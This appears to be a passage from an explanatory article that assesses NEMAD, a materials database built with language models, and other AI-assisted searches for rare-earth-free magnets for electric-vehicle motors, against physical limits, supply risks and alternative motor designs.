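Co₂FeAl (AlFeCo₂ in the preprint) has twice the Curie temperature of Nd₂Fe₁₄B. Matsushita and colleagues calculated a moment of 5.08 Bohr magnetons per formula unit and a cubic cell with sides of 5.69 ångströms, which holds four formula units. This gives a magnetization of about 1,020 kA/m, or 1.3 T. That would be enough for a useful magnet, but κ would reach 1 only if K₁ were about 1.3 MJ/m³, and the cubic crystal's anisotropy is negligible. When they added 1.5 electrons per formula unit in the calculation, the crystal became tetragonal, but its anisotropy was −0.94 MJ/m³, and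 the minus sign means that the moments tend to lie in a plane. Another candidate, Co₂FeGe, belongs to the same group of compounds that stay cubic in the calculations.

**Co₂MnGa** (MnGaCo₂) is a slightly better prospect, but only as a thin film. Gao and colleagues cite experiments in which straining the film with a different underlying crystal raised its anisotropy from 0.11 to 0.33 MJ/m³. The electron-counting rule for these alloys gives a moment of 4 Bohr magnetons. If the unit cell is about the size of Co₂FeAl's, κ is about 0.64 for the more anisotropic film. But a motor needs solid blocks of magnet, which have no underlying crystal to keep them strained.

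LiFeRh₂ is too expensive regardless of its anisotropy, because about 77% of its weight is rhodium, a precious metal. *Phase transition in the magnetocrystalline anisotropy of tetragonal Heusler alloys* (2020) warns that rhodium might make two related compounds, Rh₂FeSb and Rh₂CoSb, too expensive for magnets in electric engines, and Rh₂CoSb contains less rhodium than LiFeRh₂, about 53% by weight. Two other candidates have a similar problem: Fe₃RhN is about 36% rhodium by weight, and Fe₃PdN is about 37% palladium. Co₂FeAl is about 59% cobalt, which is much cheaper than rhodium or palladium but far more expensive than iron.

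Li₂Fe₁₂P₇ deserves a closer look because it is about 74% iron by weight, contains no precious metals or cobalt, and is not a Heusler alloy. All three models predict a Curie temperature between 640 and 740 K, well above motor temperatures. Whether it is useful would depend on its magnetization and anisotropy, and the first thing to check is whether its crystal has a unique axis.

A compound that fails as a permanent magnet may still be useful elsewhere in a motor. The rotor and stator cores are made of soft magnetic material, which has to magnetize and demagnetize easily, so low anisotropy is an advantage. Mahata and Priefer used NEMAD to look for soft magnetic alloys, but these would not replace the rare earths in the motor's permanent magnets.

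### What NEMAD offers a search for permanent magnets

Itani and colleagues write in the preprint that the study of permanent magnets requires data on magnetization, coercivity and magnetic anisotropy, and that earlier automatically built databases lacked them. NEMAD has fields for magnetization and coercivity but none for anisotropy:

| Information needed | Field in NEMAD? | How often filled |
|---|---|---|
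| Curie temperature | yes | most entries in the 2024 version |
| Crystal symmetry | yes | about 30% of ferromagnetic entries in 2024 have both crystal system and space group |
| Magnetization | yes | no published count |
| Coercivity | yes | at least 2.6% of the later version, together with a Curie temperature |
| Anisotropy constant or field | no | not applicable |
| Measurement temperature | no | not applicable |
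| Grain size and heat treatment | no | not applicable |

The 30% estimate comes from dividing the 5,176 entries with both structural features by the roughly 17,400 ferromagnetic entries. The 2.6% comes from 1,736 records that Mahata and Priefer selected from the 67,573 entries to suit their own study, so the true share could be higher.

Even so, users can do an initial screening with the existing fields. Space groups 195 to 230 are cubic, so excluding them removes most of the unsuitable crystals whose space group is recorded. If a sample was fully magnetized, its magnetization gives the upper limit on the energy product.

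A high coercivity also provides indirect evidence of anisotropy. If crystal anisotropy is what holds the magnetization in place, the coercivity H_c cannot exceed the anisotropy field, so

K₁ ≥ μ₀H_cM_s / 2

Suppose an entry lists a coercivity of 10,000 oersteds, equivalent to 1 T, and a magnetization of 800 kA/m. K₁ must then be at least 0.4 MJ/m³, and κ at least 0.7. The compound would be worth investigating if the measurement was made near room temperature. A sample that is magnetically hard at 5 K may be soft at 300 K, and NEMAD has no field for telling these cases apart. Elongated particles could also have a high coercivity because of their shape.

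A low coercivity is much weaker evidence, because the sample may have been badly processed. Li and colleagues report that neodymium magnets have a coercivity of only 0.8–0.9 T after sintering, which fuses the powder into a solid block with heat. Annealing at 520–600 °C then raises it by 25–30%. Another group reached 2 T without dysprosium or terbium by reducing the grains to about one micrometre. These samples could all appear in NEMAD under nearly the same formula, with nothing to explain why their coercivities differ.

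Adding anisotropy-field values to the database would help most, but good data would be hard to find. In *Determining the anisotropy field of permanent magnets*, Aubert, Skokov and Gutfleisch explain that the best measurements use single crystals, which cannot always be grown. They compared several methods on single crystals and on samples made of many grains, partly because machine-learning datasets need reliable values. A language model would therefore have to record the method and sample type with each value.

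### Does the database shorten the search?

NEMAD's developers argue that the database is useful because researchers cannot test every combination of elements in the laboratory. Itani told Potier that collecting the data by hand would take "an enormous amount of effort", while their system does it quickly and puts everything in one searchable place. The preprint also points to the many compounds in the database that contain no rare earths, and proposes adapting the methods to predict coercivity and magnetization.

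Jami and colleagues count nearly a million combinations of two to five elements that might yield new permanent magnets, and say that conventional research often takes two to three years of focused work on each. A model that needs only a chemical formula can estimate Curie temperatures for thousands of compounds in minutes. Even a rough estimate is useful if it keeps researchers from spending years on a compound that would lose its magnetism in a warm motor.

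But most high-temperature candidates fail for reasons other than their Curie temperature. The Materials Project already lists a crystal structure and a calculated magnetization for each compound, so the team could have screened for both with almost no extra work. Jami and colleagues started with this screen. Together with filters for stability and cost, it reduced their 8,372 compounds to 56. They then calculated the anisotropy and Curie temperature of those 56, and ten looked promising.

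Anisotropy takes the most computation to calculate because it is a tiny difference between two large energies. In *AI and Quantum Simulations for the Discovery of Rare Earth Free Magnets*, Chelikowsky, Xia and colleagues used machine learning to predict the stability and magnetization of up to a million possible structures for each alloy system, then ran quantum calculations only on the best few hundred. One result was a tetragonal compound, Fe₃CoB₂, which they report was later made and has an anisotropy of about 1.2 MJ/m³ and a magnetization of about 1.39 T. Its κ is therefore about 0.88, much closer to a neodymium magnet's than any cubic Heusler alloy's could be.

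NEMAD's models could improve a search like this by checking the Curie temperatures of the remaining compounds. Jami and colleagues calculated 1,585 K for Fe₈N, one of their two final candidates, using the mean-field approximation, which often gives values that are too high. NEMAD's predictions are based on measured temperatures, so they would be a quick and largely independent check on such a figure.

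## What other routes lead away from rare-earth magnets, and where does NEMAD fit?

Finding a new compound is one way to make electric-vehicle motors with fewer rare earths. Manufacturers can also use less dysprosium and terbium, switch to weaker magnets already on the market, or build motors without permanent magnets. NEMAD helps mainly with the search for new compounds, by making it faster to estimate one property, the Curie temperature.

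### Why the supply is a problem

The International Energy Agency (IEA) reports in *Rare earth elements have rapidly moved to the forefront* that China mined 60% of the world's magnet rare earths in 2024 and refined 91% of them. China also made 94% of sintered permanent magnets, up from about 50% in 2005. The IEA's 2026 outlook for critical minerals reports that refining became slightly less concentrated in 2025, after new projects started in the United States and output rose in Malaysia.

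In April 2025, China began requiring export licences for seven heavy rare earths, including dysprosium and terbium, and for magnets that contain them. Exports fell sharply for two months, and some carmakers cut production or briefly closed plants. Neodymium was not on the list. Henry Sanderson of the Royal United Services Institute, a British think tank, told S&P Global (2026) that he doesn't believe neodymium is in short supply outside China.

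China announced much broader controls in October 2025, which would have covered five more rare earths and foreign products made with Chinese material. It suspended them for a year after talks with the United States. AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that the suspension now runs until 10 January 2027. The suspension never covered the April 2025 licensing rules, which remain in force, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026).

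Hsiao (2026), in *China's magnet exports hit record highs*, reports that China's magnet exports reached a record in the first half of 2026, but that shipments to the United States were limited and Japan has faced new restrictions since January. Carmakers are therefore more at risk from losing access to magnets than from a worldwide shortage. China's export controls have also created a price gap between markets, with dysprosium and terbium costing about five times as much in Europe as in China, according to the IEA's 2026 outlook.

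Even so, the IEA estimates that rare earths make up about 40% of a magnet's cost but less than 1% of a vehicle's value, and that tripling their price would make a car only 0.1% more expensive. Itani's hope that new magnets could lower the cost of electric vehicles therefore looks optimistic if the savings come only from raw materials. Avoiding factory shutdowns would be worth far more. The IEA estimates that full enforcement of the October controls would put $6.5 trillion of annual production outside China at risk, nearly half of it in the car industry.

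More mines and factories outside China would also reduce the risk, without any new material. But the IEA expects existing capacity and planned expansions there to meet only about half of those countries' mining needs in 2035, a quarter of their refining needs and less than a fifth of their magnet needs. It estimates the required investment at about $60 billion over ten years. Recycling could reduce the need for newly mined material by up to 35% by 2050.

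### Using less dysprosium and terbium

The April 2025 rules cover dysprosium and terbium but not neodymium, so a neodymium magnet without heavy rare earths should not need a licence. Such magnets already exist, including the hot-deformed ones for hybrid cars described earlier, though those needed a redesigned rotor.

Spreading a little terbium or dysprosium along the grain boundaries saves most of the heavy rare earth, but the technology is hard to get outside China. The IEA reports that many patents protect it and that only one company outside China supplies the equipment, reportedly at more than ten times the Chinese price. In the United States, the AIM-MAG project, led by Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute with Ames National Laboratory as a partner, aims to use AI to improve the manufacture of magnets without heavy rare earths.

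Industry can reduce its demand for rare earths, as Japan has. After China restricted exports in 2010, the Japanese government worked with manufacturers to use less, and Japan's total rare-earth demand fell to 30% below its 2010 level, according to the IEA.

### Magnets without rare earths

Supporters of rival magnets often quote the highest energy product that the magnetization would allow, which can be very misleading for a material with modest anisotropy.

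Snyder (2025), in *The Possibility of New Ultra-Strong Complex Magnet Materials*, offers a rule of thumb that takes anisotropy into account. Snyder directs a magnet programme at ARPA-E, the US Department of Energy's agency for high-risk energy research. The rule assumes that a well-made magnet's coercivity can reach a quarter of its anisotropy field H_A, which gives

(BH)max ≈ B_s H_A / 16

where B_s is the magnetization in teslas. Since H_A = 2K₁/B_s, the estimate is simply K₁/8. It cannot exceed the limit set by the magnetization, so the smaller of the two numbers is the realistic ceiling. For Nd₂Fe₁₄B, K₁/8 is 550 kJ/m³ and the magnetization limit is 515 kJ/m³, so anisotropy is not what holds it back.

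The next table applies both limits to the main alternatives. Measured properties vary between samples, so the numbers are approximate.

| Magnet | Limit from magnetization | Estimate from anisotropy | Maturity | Chief obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ferrite, SrFe₁₂O₁₉ | 46 kJ/m³ | 44 kJ/m³ | mass production for decades | weak magnetization |
| Iron nitride, Fe₁₆N₂ | 1,050 kJ/m³ | 125 kJ/m³ | early commercial | breaks down when heated |
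| Manganese-bismuth, MnBi | 110 kJ/m³ | 110 kJ/m³ | laboratory and pilot scale | hard to make pure and dense |
| Manganese-aluminium, MnAl | 110 kJ/m³ | 210 kJ/m³ | limited past production | unstable phase, low coercivity |
| Ordered iron-nickel, FeNi | 500 kJ/m³ | 125 kJ/m³ | laboratory | atoms order far too slowly |

Ferrites are cheap iron oxides that don't rust, and they resist demagnetization better as they warm up. Good ones have a maximum energy product of 30–40 kJ/m³, about a tenth that of a strong neodymium magnet, so a motor needs roughly ten times the volume of magnet for the same magnetic energy. NREL, a US energy laboratory, estimates that an electric vehicle contains about 2 kg of magnets. The equivalent in ferrite would weigh around 13 kg. Engineers can avoid part of this increase by shaping the rotor so that its iron produces more of the torque. General Motors did this in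 the 2016 Chevrolet Volt, where one of the two motors used ferrite magnets.

Iron nitride has the highest headline number and the largest gap between the two limits. Its magnetization is probably a little higher than iron's, though researchers have disagreed about the value for decades. Its anisotropy constant is only about 1 MJ/m³, less than a quarter of Nd₂Fe₁₄B's. The compound also starts to break down into iron and another nitride at around 200 °C, the top of the temperature range for motor magnets, so manufacturers cannot sinter it in the usual way. The Minnesota company Niron Magnetics began building a factory in September 2025 with a planned output of 1,500 tons a year. At 2 kg per car, that would supply 750,000 cars if iron nitride could replace neodymium magnets kilogram for kilogram, which is doubtful.

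Fe₈N, one of Jami and colleagues' two final candidates, has the same ratio of iron to nitrogen as Fe₁₆N₂ and may be the same compound. If so, its calculated Curie temperature of 1,585 K would have little practical meaning, because the compound would decompose more than 1,000 K below that temperature.

Manganese-bismuth's coercivity rises with temperature over much of the working range, which is an unusual advantage in a hot motor. But manganese tends to separate from the melt, and the finished compound is difficult to press into a dense magnet without damaging it. Bulk samples have reached energy products of roughly 60–70 kJ/m³. Using bismuth would not remove the dependence on China, which has controlled exports of some bismuth products since February 2025.

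In the late 1970s, the Japanese company Matsushita produced manganese-aluminium magnets with a little added carbon. They reached about 55 kJ/m³, better than ferrite, but needed a costly extrusion process. Their magnetic phase is unstable and turns into non-magnetic phases if the heat treatment lasts too long. Its magnetization limits the energy product more than its anisotropy does, so more anisotropy would not help.

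Ordered iron-nickel, also called tetrataenite, occurs in meteorites. Its iron and nickel atoms sit in alternating layers, which give an otherwise magnetically soft alloy a single preferred direction of magnetization. The layers form only below about 320 °C, where the atoms barely move, but the meteorites cooled over millions of years, which gave the layers time to form. Nobody has yet found a practical way to make large blocks of it.

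None of the five looks like a direct replacement for neodymium in a compact motor. Manganese-bismuth and manganese-aluminium could fill the wide gap between ferrites and neodymium magnets, freeing rare earths for the uses that need them most. The Texas physicist Jim Chelikowsky similarly told *Wired* in 2023 that companies that can make an alternative work probably should, but that there are many reasons to look for something better than ferrite. A poster by him and his colleagues quotes the remark.

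### Motors without permanent magnets

A motor can also work without permanent magnets. In an induction motor, the stator's changing field drives currents through metal bars in the rotor, and these currents turn the rotor into an electromagnet. Tesla used this design in the original Model S in 2012. In a wound-rotor motor, the car supplies current to coils on the rotor, usually through sliding contacts. Renault used wound rotors in the Zoe, and BMW has used them since the iX3 of 2020. A reluctance motor needs no coils or magnets on its rotor, only iron shaped so that it turns to line up with the stator's field.

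All of these designs have drawbacks. Current in a rotor produces heat and uses energy, whereas a permanent magnet maintains its field without using any. Reluctance motors tend to be noisier or to deliver less torque for their size. But at high speed, the controller can weaken a wound rotor's field by reducing its current, whereas in a permanent-magnet motor it has to produce an opposing field, which can demagnetize the magnets.

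Carmakers have sold hundreds of thousands of such vehicles, so this route is far more mature than any of the new magnets. It also limits the value of a new magnet, because a weak or expensive compound would have to compete with copper coils as well as with neodymium magnets.

### Novomag, a database of calculated magnets

The closest counterpart to NEMAD is Novomag, which three American universities built to find magnets without rare earths. The *Novomag magnetic materials database* (2025) has 3,826 entries, about one for every 18 in NEMAD. It appears to be the source of the cobalt nitrides that NIST describes.

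More than 300 of the entries are iron-based magnets without rare earths that the team found with a genetic algorithm. The algorithm starts with many trial crystals, keeps those with the lowest energies, combines parts of them into new crystals and repeats. It can therefore generate structures that nobody has seen before, while NEMAD covers only materials that someone has made and measured.

Novomag also supplies the property most obviously missing from NEMAD. For each crystal, the team calculated the energy with the magnetization along different axes. For example, the anisotropy constant

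K_a−c = E_a − E_c

is the difference in energy per unit of volume between magnetization along the a axis and along the c axis. A positive value means that the c axis is easier. The entries also include each compound's distance from the convex hull.

These values were calculated with DFT and share its uncertainties, but at least one of the team's important predictions has held up, the one for the boride Fe₃CoB₂ described earlier. Its magnetization would allow an energy product of about 380 kJ/m³. Snyder's rule lowers the estimate to 150 kJ/m³, which would still be about four times that of a ferrite.

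### The iron-cobalt-zirconium search

Researchers from Ames National Laboratory, Los Alamos National Laboratory and the University of Texas searched for magnets among compounds of iron, cobalt and zirconium (Xia, Moraru and colleagues, 2025, *Accelerated discovery and design of Fe-Co-Zr magnets with tunable magnetic anisotropy*). Iron and cobalt provide the magnetization, and zirconium favours the non-cubic crystals that strong anisotropy requires.

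The team began with 29,485 known crystal structures from the Materials Project and Novomag and replaced their atoms with iron, cobalt and zirconium. Three elements can fill three kinds of site in six ways, and the team tried each arrangement at five volumes, which gave 884,550 trial crystals. A graph neural network estimated their formation energies in about ten minutes. The team kept 3,102 crystals for DFT calculations, which took less than 12 hours on 64 graphics processors and produced 531 distinct structures. Nine were stable, and 81 were close enough to stability that a laboratory might be able to make them.

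Of the nine stable compounds, Xia and colleagues consider only Fe₆Co₁₇Zr₆ a possible permanent magnet. The others are too weakly magnetic, have too little anisotropy or have in-plane anisotropy, meaning that their moments align most easily in a plane rather than along a single axis. Xia and colleagues reject Fe₁₁CoZr₆ for in-plane anisotropy, but their table lists its K₁ as +2.25 MJ/m³, and they define a positive K₁ as meaning a single easy axis. They were right to reject it if the table is missing a minus sign, but otherwise they have overlooked what would be the magnetically hardest of the nine compounds.

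They then improved Fe₆Co₁₇Zr₆ by calculating how much each atom contributes to the anisotropy. Iron atoms at one kind of site reduced the total, so they replaced those atoms with cobalt, which raised K₁ from 0.60 to 1.11 MJ/m³. The new compound, Fe₅Co₁₈Zr₆, has a calculated magnetization of 1.01 T and a hardness parameter of about 1.17, which would make it a true hard magnet. Snyder's rule gives an energy product of about 140 kJ/m³, a third of what good neodymium magnets achieve.

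The compound is also 56% cobalt by weight. The IEA's 2026 outlook reports that cobalt prices rose by around 130% in 2025 and early 2026, largely because the Democratic Republic of the Congo restricted exports. A carmaker that adopted this magnet to avoid the supply risk of rare earths could face a supply risk with cobalt instead.

Xia and colleagues made no samples. They take it as validation that three of their nine stable compounds also appear in GNoME, Google DeepMind's database of predicted crystals. The overlap supports their search method, but both groups judged stability with DFT, so both sets of results could contain the same DFT errors.

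### Newer AI projects

In June 2026, Ames National Laboratory's *Ames Lab scientist provides AI-driven roadmap for future permanent magnet design* described a plan by Prashant Singh to combine physics-based models, large-scale simulations and AI systems that can reason about a design. Researchers would state their requirements, including cost and availability, and the system would suggest materials. The plan covers magnetization, resistance to demagnetization and performance at high temperatures. The announcement reports no new compound and no sample.

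Singh's argument for including physics applies to NEMAD. He says a model trained only on data gives predictions only "within the range of information you have". The large errors for unfamiliar compounds in Burganova and colleagues' test support this, although a physics-based model can also fail when its approximations don't hold.

An earlier Ames project tested its predictions by making and measuring new alloys, which NEMAD has not done. *Researchers use AI to find new magnetic materials without critical elements* describes the project's model of Curie temperatures and the alloys, which were made of cerium, zirconium and iron. Cerium is a rare earth, but it is abundant. The laboratory says the predictions were successful.

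The University of Houston leads GAMBIT, a project that will look for magnets among borides and carbides. KWBU's *UH, Rice professors receive nearly $3M grant from Department of Energy* reported the project's federal grant in September 2026. According to Rice University's *Rice brings AI expertise to DOE-backed search for next-generation magnets*, the grant is $2.9 million over three years, and Rice will use AI and atomic-scale calculations to choose materials for testing. The partners include Carrier Global, which makes cooling equipment, and Newfound Materials, a startup that could eventually sell the magnets.

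The money comes from MAGNITO, Snyder's programme at ARPA-E. Its proposed targets were a magnetization above 2.5 T or an energy product above 800 kJ/m³, twice that of today's best magnets. By Snyder's rule, reaching 800 kJ/m³ would require a K₁ of at least 6.4 MJ/m³. That is nearly 50% more than Nd₂Fe₁₄B has and several times more than Fe₃CoB₂ or Fe₅Co₁₈Zr₆ has.

MAGNITO's main aim is to develop stronger magnets, and avoiding rare earths is optional. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Categorical Exclusion Determination Form* (2026) lists 12 of MAGNITO's 14 projects, including one on "Powerful Rare-Earth Magnets" and another on magnets made with uranium. A stronger rare-earth magnet could still reduce demand for rare earths, because each motor would need less magnet material. Another project, at Iowa State University and Ames, has $2.7 million to screen compounds with machine learning and then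 make and test the best ones.

The searches differ most in what they do after the first prediction:

| Project | Predicts anisotropy? | Checks stability? | Makes and measures samples? |
|---|---|---|---|
| NEMAD's screening | no | uses the Materials Project's calculations | no |
| Novomag | yes | yes | yes, for a few compounds |
| Iron-cobalt-zirconium search | yes | yes | no |
| Ames workflow, June 2026 | proposed | not specified | none reported |
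| Houston-Rice project | no results yet | no results yet | planned |

### From a predicted compound to a car

A compound has to pass through roughly these stages before it can drive a car:

1. Researchers choose a group of compounds and find out what others have already measured.
2. They estimate each compound's Curie temperature.
3. They calculate its stability, magnetization and anisotropy.
4. They make a small sample and measure it.
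5. They develop a grain structure that gives the magnet enough coercivity.
6. They make solid magnets of useful size at an acceptable cost.
7. A carmaker designs a motor around the magnet and tests it for durability.

NEMAD speeds up the first two stages. Its value is clearest in the second, because Curie temperature is harder to calculate for many compounds than the other calculable properties. Snyder describes magnetization as relatively easy to calculate for large numbers of compounds and says anisotropy could be, but classes Curie temperature calculations as "demonstrated but not high throughput".

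In the iron-cobalt-zirconium search, Xia and colleagues calculated thousands of energies but reported Curie temperatures for only three compounds. For Fe₅Co₁₈Zr₆, the mean-field approximation gave 1,648 K, which is higher than cobalt's 1,388 K even though zirconium dilutes the magnetic atoms. As with Fe₈N, NEMAD's models could have provided a quick second estimate, here for all 90 stable and nearly stable compounds. They could not have confirmed 1,648 K, because a random forest never predicts a value above the highest in its training data, but they could have shown whether measured compounds with similar compositions have Curie temperatures close to it. They would also have predicted the same Curie temperature for the two stable forms of Fe₈CoZr₃, which share a composition but have calculated anisotropies that differ by a factor of two.

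The later stages usually take much longer. The most successful example, Nd₂Fe₁₄B, came from laboratory work rather than a computer prediction. Masato Sagawa at Sumitomo Special Metals in Japan made the first sintered magnets from it in 1982, while a group at General Motors found the same compound independently. Both companies announced their results in 1983. Commercial production followed within months of the discovery, according to Snyder, partly because several manufacturing methods worked. Toyota put neodymium magnets in the drive motor of the first Prius, which went on sale in December 1997, 15 years after Sagawa's first magnets. Much of that delay was unrelated to the magnet, because a hybrid car also needed suitable batteries and electronics.

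Saving a few weeks on Curie temperatures would barely have changed that timetable. A database like NEMAD could matter more by changing which compounds researchers test in the laboratory. Snyder suggests judging any search method by whether it would have found Nd₂Fe₁₄B. The compound would pass NEMAD's 500 K threshold if the model's error were small enough, but it would rank below all eight known Heusler alloys in the preprint on a list ordered by Curie temperature.
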